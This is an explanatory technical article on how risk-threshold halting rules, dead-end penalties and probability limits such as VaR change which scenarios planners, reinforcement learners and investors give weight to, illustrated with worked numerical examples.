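# How risk-threshold halting rules change which scenarios a planning or optimisation system prioritises

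## What is a risk-threshold halting rule?

A risk-threshold halting rule stops a process when the predicted loss passes a limit set in advance. The process may be a robot carrying out a plan, a search through possible plans, or a training run in a simulator. Engineers use such rules to limit damage by stopping a machine in time. A halting rule can also change how much some scenarios count when a system compares its options, because the system plans or learns for a world in which those scenarios end early.

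A parcel delivery robot might be able to reach a customer by either a short, wet ramp beside a cycle path or a longer stretch of pavement. Its software predicts how much damage the trip will do, and if the expected damage is more than $100, the robot halts and calls a person. The rule has three parts: the predicted quantity (expected damage), the limit ($100), and what it halts (the trip).

### The quantity and the limit

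Nobody knows before the trip what the loss will be, so the rule has to reduce the possible losses to one number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, call any function that does this a risk metric. Robotics mostly uses the expected cost and the worst case, and they consider both inadequate for many uses. Expected cost could show that a self-driving car does not crash on average, which would not reassure a passenger much. Under the worst-case measure, a car whose goal is never to crash would never drive.

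Several metrics lie between these extremes. One is the probability of harm, meaning the chance that the loss exceeds some figure; a requirement that keeps this chance below a set level is a chance constraint. Another is value-at-risk (VaR), a quantile of the loss. For a random loss Z and a small probability α,

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z such that P(Z > z) ≤ α.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases.

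Some invented figures for the ramp show how much the choice matters. In the first case, 95% of trips do no damage, 4% end in a scrape ($200), 0.9% end with the robot falling down the bank ($5,000), and 0.1% end in a collision with a cyclist ($100,000). In the second case, the collision costs ten times as much and everything else stays the same.

| Quantity predicted for the ramp | Collision costs $100,000 | Collision costs $1,000,000 |
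|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $153 | $1,053 |
| Probability of a loss above $1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| VaR at 2% | $200 | $200 |
| CVaR at 2% | $7,350 | $52,350 |
| Worst case | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

A halting rule that uses either the probability of harm or VaR treats the two columns as the same situation. Majumdar and Pavone similarly point out that chance constraints do not respond to changes in cost above the threshold. They consider such constraints suitable for yes-or-no events but not for outcomes that range from bad to much worse. The choice of quantity alone can therefore make a halting rule insensitive to severity.

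The form of the limit depends on the quantity being limited. A limit on expected loss is a single figure, such as $100. To limit the probability of harm, the designer has to choose both how large a loss counts as harm and how high a probability of it to tolerate. In the table, raising the loss that counts as harm from $1,000 to $10,000 would cut the probability of harm from 1% to 0.1%, because falls down the bank would no longer count.

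### What the rule stops

A rule can stop a plan or action during execution, as when the robot brakes at the top of the ramp. It can also stop the evaluation of a branch during search. For example, while the robot is still at the depot, its planner stops simulating the ramp once the simulated damage passes the limit. In training, a rule can end an episode and return a simulated robot to the start as soon as it has done too much damage.

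All three have counterparts in published research. For execution, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes a planner that can accept a fixed penalty and give up wherever the cost of reaching the goal would be at least as high. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single actions, with a guardrail that scores each tap or swipe proposed by a phone-operating AI agent and allows only those that score at or below a risk threshold. For training, *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that ends an episode once it violates a cost constraint. This rule acts on cost the learner has already incurred, whereas the robot's rule acts on a forecast.

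These stops have different benefits and drawbacks. Braking on the ramp prevents real damage but makes the parcel late. Dropping a branch saves computing time but leaves the rest of the branch unexplored, and it doesn't directly prevent damage because nothing has happened yet. Ending an episode in a simulator also saves time, but the system gets no experience of what lies past the limit. On a physical robot, the same rule would also prevent breakages.

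### The robot as a sequence of decisions

The usual mathematical model for such a machine is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (where the robot is, how wet the ground is, who is nearby), actions (drive on, turn, wait), transition probabilities (how often driving on a wet ramp leads to a slip) and a reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value function gives the total reward that a policy π will collect on average from a state s onwards:

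V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets discounting as an assumption that the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. If each step takes a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, the process is expected to last about two seconds. Ordinary discounting therefore already includes a chance of stopping, but that chance is the same in safe and dangerous states, whereas a halting rule ends the process where the predicted loss is high.

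In an MDP, an episode (one run from start to finish) ends in a terminal state, which leads only to itself and yields no further reward. A halting rule adds another way into a terminal state. The value function then leaves out everything that would have happened after the stop and instead includes the stop cost, a loss set by the designer, such as $50 for sending someone to fetch the robot.

A scenario is one possible course of events, with a probability and a loss. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) defines it more exactly, as a starting state plus a sequence of random numbers, one for each step. A simulator takes the current state, the chosen action and the next random number, and returns the next state with no further chance involved. The scenario fixes the random numbers but not the robot's actions, so it has a definite loss only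 under a particular policy. For example, a cyclist who comes round the bend at the twelfth step may cost $100,000 if the robot is on the ramp and nothing if it is on the pavement.

Designers who want to limit damage often turn to a constrained MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

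where J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy, J_c(π) its expected total cost, and d the bound. For the robot, this could mean making as many deliveries as possible while average damage stays at or below $100 a trip.

This constraint resembles the halting rule but can permit quite different behaviour. Suppose the pavement has an expected loss of $20. A policy that randomly picks the ramp on 60% of trips and the pavement on the rest averages just under $100, so it satisfies the constraint. (Randomised policies are normal here, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that mixing actions is sometimes the only way to meet the bounds exactly.) The halting rule assesses each trip separately and, if the prediction is accurate, stops every trip down the ramp because its expected loss of $153 is over the limit. An average of $100 can also include an occasional loss of $100,000. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement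 Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a bound on expected cost is weaker than a requirement that holds at every step, and that it also differs from a chance constraint on the whole run.

Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a modeller can impose a limit at every step by making any violation lead to an absorbing failure state with a heavy penalty. This is effectively a halting rule, with the penalty as its stop cost.

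### Two senses of priority

A planner can prioritise a scenario in two senses. The scenario may have a large weight in the objective, so that its probability and loss strongly affect the number that the planner optimises. Or the planner may devote a large share of its simulations, search steps or training data to the scenario.

On the ramp, with the original figures, the collision happens once in a thousand trips but contributes $100 of the $153 expected loss, or 65%. A constrained MDP preserves these proportions within the cost. A standard way to solve one is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, which penalises every dollar of damage at the same rate, whichever scenario it comes from.

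A planner can rarely examine every possible future, so it has to limit its effort to some of them. In *DESPOT* (2016), a planner for robots with imperfect sensors evaluates each policy by its average result over a set of randomly sampled scenarios. With |A| actions, |Z| possible observations and a horizon of D steps, the full tree of futures has on the order of |A|^D |Z|^D nodes, while a tree built from K sampled scenarios has only about |A|^D K.

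Suppose the delivery robot samples 500 scenarios for the ramp at their natural frequency. The chance that none of them contains a collision is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The estimated expected loss is then near $53, which is under the limit, and the robot normally sets off. A single sampled collision adds $200 to the estimate, which is enough for the rule to stop the trip. The rule therefore closes the ramp in roughly two cases out of five, when it should close it every time. This happens because the halting rule depends on the sampled estimate, and the collision gets on average only a thousandth of the samples despite carrying most of the weight in the objective.

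Luo and colleagues describe the same danger for a self-driving car among pedestrians, where hitting someone is improbable but very severe, and a planner that fails to sample the event often ends up with a worse plan. They use importance sampling, in which the planner draws scenarios from a distribution q instead of the natural distribution p and multiplies each result by p/q to correct for the difference. If collisions make up 20% of the robot's draws, the loss from each one is multiplied by 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. The expected loss is still $153, but the estimate no longer depends on whether one collision happens to be drawn.

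The distribution that gives the steadiest estimate draws each scenario in proportion to its probability times the size of its loss. For the ramp, about 65% of the draws would be collisions, 29% falls and 5% scrapes, with no harmless trips. A planner cannot normally start from this distribution, because computing it requires the expectation that the planner is trying to estimate. Luo and colleagues instead learn a usable distribution before the robot goes into service.

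Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, studied the problem in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation. In one of their test problems, a rover crosses a 7-by-5 grid with hidden mines in about a tenth of the cells, and an explosion brings a loss of 10,000. The expected loss includes the mines in full, but rare large losses make the simulated averages unreliable. In a simpler test, a standard selection method had to choose between two options with ordinary losses of about 30 and 70, each with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 instead. With an exploration setting that suited the catastrophe-free version, the method picked the better option only about 60% of the time. One technique they propose is splitting, in which the search makes several copies of any simulated path that comes close to the catastrophe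 and runs each one onwards.

Low effort is sometimes justified, however. Kolobov and colleagues describe heuristic search methods that start from optimistic cost estimates and never store or update many of the states that look bad even under those estimates. These methods can still find the best policy as long as the starting estimates never exceed the true costs. If the ramp is worse than the pavement even under optimistic estimates, the planner doesn't need to explore the ramp in detail. The robot with 500 samples has no such bound, and its samples didn't happen to include the collision.

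The opposite mismatch is also possible. The robot's makers might put a lot of effort into simulating thousands of collisions to train an accurate damage predictor, but then have the planner charge $50 for every stop. Wherever the predictor triggers a stop, a fall that would have cost $5,000 and a collision that would have cost $100,000 both enter the objective as $50. This raises the main question about halting rules, which is whether, once the system predicts that the rule will stop it, its choices still depend on how bad the outcome would have been without the stop.

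## If stopping caps the loss, does severity still matter to the planner?

Severity matters up to the penalty the planner assigns to stopping. Beyond that, only the probability of having to stop matters. The finite-penalty model of Kolobov and colleagues, in which a planner can give up by accepting a fixed penalty, shows how this happens.

They developed the model to fill a gap in the stochastic shortest path problem, a standard kind of MDP. Every action in such a problem has a cost, and the planner looks for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard version assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. That assumption is false if the machine can get into a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal. For example, a robot in a building might fall down a staircase.

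Costs keep accumulating in a dead end, so any policy with a chance of reaching one has an infinite expected cost. If every available policy has such a chance, the planner can't use expected cost to rank a policy that fails one time in a thousand above one that fails nine times in ten.

### From a penalty to a cap

An obvious fix is to assign a finite penalty D for entering a dead end and stop the process there. Kolobov and colleagues found two problems with this. Dead ends aren't known in advance, so the planner has to identify them while planning. The penalty can also make a state from which the goal is still reachable rate worse than a dead end.

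Their example is a state with only one action. The action costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost of the state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and carries a 99% chance of a further cost of 100, so the expected cost is 100.01. A dead end costs only 100, so the planner ranks it above the other state, even though that state still offers a 1% chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues add that increasing D doesn't solve the problem in general. A larger D would correct the ranking of this particular state if the action still cost 1.01, but for every D there is a similar state whose expected cost is ε higher than that of a dead end.

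They therefore changed what the penalty means. In any state where the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, the agent pays D and the process stops. The lowest expected cost J(s) from a state s then satisfies a capped version of the Bellman equation, which defines the cost of each state from the costs of the states that can follow it:

J(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) J(s′) ] }.

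Here C(s,a) is the cost of action a, T(s,a,s′) is the probability that it leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The part in square brackets is the ordinary calculation, which adds the immediate cost of an action to the average cost of wherever it leads. The outer minimum applies the cap. Kolobov and colleagues prove that the cap is equivalent to giving the agent one extra action in every state, which has cost D and leads straight to the goal. Existing planning algorithms can therefore solve the capped problem with little change.

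The cap removes the paradox, since the state that used to cost D + ε now costs D, the same as a dead end. It also reduces the cost of every other state above D to D. With D = 100, three states with uncapped costs of 100.01, 5,000 and 100,000 all have J = 100. The planner calculates the costs of earlier states from J, so those costs lose the same information. An action with a 1% chance of leading to the 100,000 state adds 1 to the expected cost, and so does an action with a 1% chance of leading to the 100.01 state. The planner can still distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance, and a cost of 40 from a cost of 80.

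In this model, D is both the limit at which the agent stops and the stop cost. Setting the two separately can make the planner prefer a more dangerous state. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of $100 and a stop cost of $50. In a state with an expected loss of $90, it carries on and the planner counts $90. In a state with an expected loss of $120, it stops and the planner counts only $50. Using D for both prevents this, because the planner then never counts a smaller loss for a state above the limit than for one below it.

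Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same cap to a system that must learn the transition probabilities by trial. Their learner can return to the start at any moment for a fixed penalty, which must be at least the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from the start. They truncate the value function at that penalty. Their bound on the extra cost of learning has the same form as in problems without dead ends, with the penalty replacing a term that a dead end would make infinite. They also assume that the return to the start always works. The extra action in the finite-penalty model is equally reliable.

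### How the cap saves effort

The cap also reduces the effort a planner spends on bad states. Heuristic search raises its optimistic cost estimates as it explores, but under the capped equation an estimate can't rise past D. Once an estimate reaches D, the planner can stop refining it, whether the true cost is 101 or a million.

Kolobov and colleagues describe a case in which the search needs many updates to finish with a dead end. The dead end starts with an estimate of 0, and all its actions lead back to it at a cost of 1. Each update adds 1 to the estimate, so the search needs D updates, which is 500 if D is 500 and half a billion if D is 5·10⁸.

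Their planner mostly avoided this problem by using heuristics that detected most dead ends and assigned them the penalty D in a single step. On 21 benchmark problems, raising D from 500 to 5·10⁸ changed solving time by at most a factor of 1.5. When the researchers switched the heuristics off and started every estimate at 0, solving times rose by orders of magnitude. Good dead-end detection therefore lets the planner use a large penalty for dead ends without examining them at length.

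More recent planners skip even more. Ordinary heuristic search considers either all of a state's actions or none of them. Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, describe an algorithm that starts with only the action that has the lowest estimated cost in a state and adds another only when its estimated cost falls below the state's current value. The algorithm considered between 43% and 65% of the actions that its predecessor did and ran up to three times as fast, while still guaranteeing an optimal policy. Before finishing, it checks the accuracy of its estimates only in states that the chosen policy can reach, so estimates elsewhere may remain rough.

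Schmalz and Trevizan handle dead ends with a fixed penalty, D, using a method from Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux's *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (2017). They set D to 500 in most of their test problems but to 10⁷ in a printer-scheduling problem, because single actions there have such high costs. With a penalty of 500, giving up would presumably have had a lower cost than printing.

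A planner can also drop bad states without rating how bad they are. *PRP Rebooted* (2023) describes a planner for problems in which actions have several possible outcomes. When it finds a dead end, it works backwards to list the actions that could lead there and forbids them in later passes. It also abandons the part of the current search that descends from the dead end's parent. A state counts as a dead end if the planner can't guarantee reaching the goal from it, regardless of how bad the failure would be.

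Skipping these states does no harm if the cap is right, but it makes a wrong cap harder to correct. If an engineer later discovers that the stop sometimes fails, the planner may have no useful estimate of what happens after a failure, and it has to go back and explore the states it skipped.

### What happens as D grows

A designer worried about severe failures might raise D, the dead-end penalty. Kolobov and colleagues show the effect with a small example. From the starting state, a risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1 + D/2. A safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal.

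At D = 4 both actions have an expected cost of 3, so the planner ranks certain success and a 50% chance of it equally. Above 4 it chooses the safe action, and between 2 and 4 it chooses the risky one. Below 2, giving up at once has the lowest expected cost. The probability of success affects the planner's choice only through the expected cost.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every such problem has a finite threshold for D above which the best policies are the same as in a model with an infinite penalty. In that model, the planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. One case they had in mind was an ascent of Mount Everest, where the climbers may place infinite value on their lives. They know of no principled way to find the threshold, but D = 500 was high enough on all their benchmarks. The finite-penalty version was also at least ten times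 faster to solve.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, sees drawbacks in both versions. With a finite penalty, the designer can't easily tell what probability of failure a given D will produce. With an infinite penalty, the policy may be too conservative, because it accepts any cost for the smallest gain in the chance of success. Otsubo instead bounds the probability of failure directly.

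Raising D makes the planner more cautious about failure in general, but it doesn't rank dead ends against each other. A robot that has jammed its wheels and a robot that has fallen on someone may both be unable to finish the delivery. If the model records only that they can't reach the goal, the planner treats them as equally bad at D = 500, at D = 5·10⁸ and under the infinite penalty. To distinguish them, the model has to give each one its own loss, and D has to be higher than at least one of those losses.

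### Three scenarios and a stop

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on priorities. Suppose a machine is about to start a job in which one of three things can go wrong. The rule stops the machine once the predicted loss reaches 100, and stopping itself causes a loss of 100. The machine recognises each scenario before the loss occurs, and we assume for now that the stop always works. The expected loss at the start is 14, so the rule lets the job begin.

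| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss without the rule | Contribution with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Major | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme | 0.002 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 14 | 4.2 |

The rule cuts the extreme scenario's share of the expected loss from 71% to 5%. The minor and major scenarios contribute the same amounts as before, but they now make up the other 95%.

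This changes which precautions are worth taking. Suppose moving the machine more slowly would halve the loss in the extreme scenario to 2,500. Without the rule, this would reduce the average loss by 5, so the planner would accept a delay that added 3. With the rule, it would not reduce the average loss at all, because a predicted loss of 2,500 triggers the same stop as one of 5,000. The planner would reject the slower speed even if the delay added almost nothing to the loss. Even if the extreme loss were five million, the scenario would still contribute only 0.2 to the average under the rule.

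A precaution that makes the extreme scenario less likely keeps some value under the rule, because the machine stops less often. Halving that scenario's probability saves 0.1 with the rule and 5 without it. Halving the minor scenario's probability saves 1 in both cases. The planner therefore gains ten times as much from halving the probability of the minor scenario as from halving that of the extreme one, compared with a fifth as much without the rule.

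The halting rule reduces both the extreme scenario's weight in the objective and its share of the planner's simulations. With the same numbers, a planner using importance sampling in proportion to probability times loss would run 71% of its simulations on the extreme scenario without the rule and about 5% with it.

### When neglect is rational

If the stop always works, the planner is right to ignore how bad the extreme scenario would have been. The loss of 5,000 never happens, so the true expected loss of the job is 4.2, and a planner that used 14 would be wrong. Choosing the slower speed would add 3, raising the total from 4.2 to 7.2, without protecting anyone.

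Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with a concert. Someone has an expensive ticket for a show in another city but remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly get them there. A regular airline is much cheaper, but they might miss a connection. The most they can lose by missing the show is the price of the ticket, so they should take the airline. Say the ticket cost $300, the airline charges $200 and the chance of missing the connection is 30%. Including the possible loss of the ticket, the airline costs $290 on average, which is less than any private jet would cost.

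The defence works for the concert because $300 is the whole loss. The penalty in a planning model isn't always the whole loss. In one of Schmalz and Trevizan's test problems, a car gets a flat tyre on half of its moves and can go no further if it has no spare. The penalty of 500 gives the planner a finite number to work with, but it doesn't get the car moving again. This doesn't matter in the test problem, because every stranded car has failed in the same way. It would matter for a robot that has fallen down a staircase, because the fall has already happened by the time the planner applies the penalty D. If the fall injured someone, D would have to include the injury.

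So the defence depends on what the stop does in the physical world. It holds if braking prevents the collision and D covers all losses from braking, including any harm it causes. If the planner stops counting losses at D but the damage continues, the true expected loss is still 14 and the neglect is a mistake.

### A stop that sometimes fails

Real stops usually fall between these cases, because they prevent the loss most of the time. Let f be the probability that the stop fails when the machine needs it. Suppose that a failure brings the full loss L, and a success costs D. A scenario with probability p then contributes

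p[(1 − f)D + fL] = p[D + f(L − D)].

If the stop never fails, f is zero and L drops out of the second form. Otherwise, each extra unit of loss in the scenario adds pf to the total, so severity matters in proportion to how often the stop fails.

The extreme scenario contributes 0.2 + 9.8f. The minor and major scenarios still contribute 2 each, because the minor one never triggers the stop and the major one causes a loss of 100 whether or not the stop works.

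| How often the stop fails | Contribution of the extreme scenario | Share of total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 | 5% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.30 | 7% |
| 1 time in 10 | 1.18 | 23% |
| About 18 times in 100 | 2 | 33% |
| Always | 10 | 71% |

If the stop fails one time in ten, a planner that assumes a perfect stop underestimates the extreme scenario's contribution by a factor of almost six. Even with these failures counted, the extreme scenario contributes less than either the minor or the major one. Its contribution equals each of theirs at a failure rate of about 18%.

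The precautions also regain some of their value. At a failure rate of one in ten, halving the extreme loss saves 0.5 and halving its probability saves 0.59. The slower speed is worth using if its cost is below 0.5, but its original cost was 3, which would be justified only if the stop failed at least 60% of the time. With a moderately unreliable stop, the planner can therefore still be justified in giving the extreme scenario much less weight than it would without a rule, but not in ignoring severity.

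The larger the loss a stop is meant to prevent, the more reliable the stop has to be. If the extreme loss were 500,000 instead of 5,000, the scenario would match the others at a failure rate of only 0.18%. At a 1% failure rate, it would contribute about 10.2, or 72% of the total. The designer therefore has to estimate how severe the worst scenarios are before deciding that the planner can ignore their severity.

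The failure rate must also include every way the stop can come too late. The cap works only if the machine can detect the danger while there is still time to avoid it. If a cyclist appears a metre in front of the robot, there may be no time to stop, and the collision then counts in full. Suppose the damage predictor misses 8% of extreme scenarios and the brakes fail in 2% of the rest. The combined failure rate is 1 − 0.92 × 0.98, or nearly 10%, which is about five times the failure rate of the brakes alone.

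An average failure rate can also hide a stop that fails more often in extreme scenarios than in others. In the example, the rule triggers in 2.2% of jobs, and ten of every eleven triggers come from the major scenario. Suppose the stop fails on 2% of all triggers, and only in the extreme scenario, perhaps because events there unfold too quickly. The failure rate in the extreme scenario is then 22%. A planner using the 2% average would estimate that scenario's contribution at about 0.4, when it is actually about 2.4, which is more than either the minor or the major scenario contributes.

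## What does an optimiser do when only the probability of a large loss is limited?

Once the optimiser has made a large loss rare enough, the limit gives it no reason to make that loss smaller. If the worst scenarios are also the most expensive to guard against, the cheapest plan that meets the limit leaves those scenarios unprotected.

Designers still have a good reason to use such a limit, because it controls the probability of failure directly, as Otsubo's bound does. For a loss Z, a limit ℓ and an allowed probability α, the chance constraint is

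P(Z > ℓ) ≤ α.

This is the same condition as VaR_α(Z) ≤ ℓ. A CVaR bound is stricter because it requires the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases to be at most ℓ.

### How a probability limit stops a process

A chance constraint on its own only narrows the choice of plans. It acts as a halting rule if the system is set not to run any plan that fails it, or if the process ends at the first violation.

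Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, study MDPs with error states, which are dangerous or undesirable states that end the process. A policy's risk is the probability that it ever reaches an error state from the start, and their learner looks for the highest-value policy whose risk is at most ω. One of their motivating examples is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. A designer could give the explosion a large negative reward, but would then not know how likely an explosion remained. They also think it inappropriate to combine the harm of an explosion with the plant's yield when lives are at stake.

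Geibel and Wysotzki's main test is a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller should keep the outflow close to 0.8 for 16 time steps. Random inflows change the level in the tank, which has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward at each step is −(outflow − 0.8)². When the level first leaves its range, the simulation ends and the learner gives the error state a value of zero. They justify the zero by noting that the controller could choose 0.8 from then on, because later violations "do not make things worse" for the chance constraint.

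No reward in this problem is positive, so zero is the best value any state can have. The reward therefore doesn't penalise a violation, and a violation even removes the need for further corrections to the outflow. Only the limit on probability discourages violations. Under that limit, a level slightly above 0.75 would count the same as a tank that floods the building.

The learning algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the value of the policy, ρ its risk and ξ a weight. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the lowest risk it can find, and raises ξ until the risk passes ω. Geibel and Wysotzki note that, if value and risk use the same discount factor, this is equivalent to subtracting 1/ξ from the reward whenever the process enters an error state. This amounts to a fixed penalty for stopping, much like D in the finite-penalty model. The algorithm sets the penalty, rather than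 the designer, but it is still the same for every error state.

The controller uses whatever allowance the limit gives it. With an allowed violation probability of 10%, the squared deviations from the ideal outflow added up to about 0.020 on average. With 20%, they fell to about 0.0076, and the chosen outflows moved closer to a constant 0.8. (An earlier analytical method had achieved 0.048 and 0.012.)

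In another of their tests, stopping does deprive the agent of a possible reward. The agent moves on a 6-by-6 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, unless it enters an error state first. That possible loss alone didn't make the agent cautious enough. The policy with the highest value had 13 states with a risk above the limit of 0.13, compared with 11 for the policy with the lowest risk. The algorithm settled on a policy between the two, which also had 11.

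### Two plans that pass the same test

Suppose a plan may have at most a 1% chance of losing more than 100. Plans A and B both meet this limit, but it doesn't restrict how much more than 100 either plan could lose.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain cost | 10 | 9 |
| Possible loss | 200 | 10,000 |
| Probability of that loss | 1% | 1% |
| VaR at 1% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 1% | 200 | 10,000 |
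| Expected excess over 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Certain cost plus expected loss | 12 | 109 |

An optimiser that minimises the certain cost picks B, which saves 1 but adds 98 to the expected loss. It would make the same choice if B's possible loss were ten million. Any system that records harm only as present or absent has this problem, including an AI guardrail that labels actions safe or unsafe.

The limit can also exclude a better plan. Suppose plan C costs 8 and has a 1.1% chance of losing 150. Its cost plus expected loss is 9.65, the lowest of the three plans, but the limit excludes it because the chance of loss is slightly too high.

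A limit on the expected excess would separate these plans sensibly. With a limit of 5, A and C would pass and B would fail. A CVaR limit of 1,000 would give the same result.

### Which precautions the optimiser buys

The choice of risk measure also affects whether an optimiser pays to prevent a loss or to reduce its size. In *Strategic Risk Reduction*, Chong (2026) studies someone who has no insurance and can buy two kinds of precaution. Self-protection makes a loss less probable, as firewalls and phishing training do for cyberattacks, and self-insurance makes it smaller, as backups and disaster recovery do.

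The model has a single possible loss of size l with probability p. The owner of the risk minimises the cost of precautions plus a risk measure of the remaining loss. Here VaR is part of the objective rather than a constraint, but it has the same threshold. At an allowed probability α, VaR is zero if p ≤ α and l if p > α.

Chong shows that three cases can arise:

- If p is already at or below α, the owner buys nothing.
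- If no affordable or unaffordable amount of self-protection can bring p down to α, the owner buys no self-protection at all and considers only self-insurance.
- If self-protection can bring p down to α, the owner either buys exactly enough to do so and leaves the loss at full size, or buys only self-insurance, whichever has the lower total.

Using both precautions together is never necessary, even if buying one makes the other cheaper.

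Suppose α is 1% and the owner faces a 2% chance of losing 10,000. Firewalls that reduce the chance to 1% cut the VaR from 10,000 to zero. After that, backups that would halve the loss are not worth buying even at a price of 1, although they would reduce the expected loss from 100 to 50.

CVaR in this model is l × min(p/α, 1), so reducing the severity of the loss always lowers it, but reducing the probability lowers it only when the probability falls below α. With the firewalls in place, halving the loss reduces CVaR from 10,000 to 5,000. The backups therefore have a high value, and the best plan under CVaR can combine the two precautions. However, CVaR stays at 10,000 while the probability falls from 2% to 1%, so the firewalls alone would appear useless, although they halve the expected loss.

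### An investor who dislikes large losses

The optimiser that chose plan B counted only the certain cost. If its objective also included the losses, it would choose A over B. Even then, a limit on the probability of a large loss can make the worst outcomes worse.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, prove this for an investor who maximises the expected utility of wealth W at a fixed date. The utility function u is concave, so each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. The investor also has to keep the probability of ending below a floor F at or below α:

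maximise E[u(W)] subject to P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α and E[hW] ≤ the budget.

The budget condition contains a state price, h, which is the price of a dollar paid only in one state, divided by the probability of that state. It is high in bad times, when output and share prices are low. The model assumes a complete market, in which the investor can buy any pattern of wealth across states that the budget allows. The limit has no effect when α = 1, and when α = 0 the investor must stay above the floor in every state.

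Their Proposition 1 divides the best plan into three regions:

- In good states, where h < h₁, the investor holds I(yh).
- In intermediate states, where h₁ ≤ h < h₂, the investor holds exactly F.
- In bad states, where h ≥ h₂, the investor again holds I(yh).

Here I is the inverse of marginal utility u′, and y is a multiplier that rises as the budget gets tighter. The first boundary is h₁ = u′(F)/y. The second is the value that h exceeds with probability α. An investor without the limit would hold I(yh) for every value of h, with a smaller y.

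In the proof, the limit enters the calculation for each state as a fixed bonus for raising wealth to the floor F, with the same bonus for every percentage point of probability. Raising wealth to F costs more in states where h is higher, because each dollar is more expensive there and the investor would otherwise hold less. Above h₂ the cost exceeds the bonus, so the investor leaves wealth below F in these worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α. Which states these are doesn't depend on how much the investor dislikes risk or on initial wealth.

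The investor has to pay for protection in the intermediate states out of the same budget, which leaves less wealth in both the good and the bad states than an investor without the limit would hold there. Basak and Shapiro also prove, for a standard family of utility functions and constant market conditions, that expected losses in the bad states are at least as large as without the limit.

One of their numerical examples uses logarithmic utility, initial wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a one-year horizon and α = 1%, which puts the boundaries at h₁ = 0.99 and h₂ = 2.23. The investor ends the year with 0.90 just below h₂ but, by their formula, with only about 0.40 just above it, where an investor without the limit would have about 0.45.

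The limit also changes behaviour during the year. As conditions approach the boundary of the bad states, the investor moves more wealth into shares than an investor without the limit would, hoping still to reach the floor. When conditions are so bad that recovery is very unlikely, the extra risk-taking fades.

Basak and Shapiro find that this demand makes the whole market more volatile when prices are down. But *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, 2002) modifies Basak and Shapiro's market model and finds that, in most cases, VaR limits reduce volatility and make severe market losses less probable. The exceptions arise mainly when investors consume a large share of their wealth or when α is relatively high. Gambling in very bad states can then raise the probability of extreme losses.

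### Limiting the expected loss

The remedy that Basak and Shapiro propose is to limit the expected shortfall below the floor, with each state weighted by its price:

E[h(F − W) counted only where W ≤ F] ≤ ε.

Every dollar of shortfall now counts towards the limit. The investor still accepts losses in the worst states, because protection is most expensive there, but partly insures against them. The investor has more wealth in those states than with no limit, and never puts a larger fraction of it into stocks than an unconstrained investor would.

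The table compares the three investors in the setting above, with ε equal to 1% of initial wealth. The figures follow from Basak and Shapiro's formulas.

| | No limit | Probability limit | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending below 0.9 | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| Average shortfall below 0.9, all cases | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of cases | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
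| Wealth in good states, relative to no limit | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The probability limit makes losses much rarer here and cuts the average shortfall by about nine-tenths. It does harm only in the worst 1% of cases, where losses are modestly larger than they would be with no limit. Across all the settings that Basak and Shapiro tried, losses in the worst states were 101% to 110% of those without a limit.

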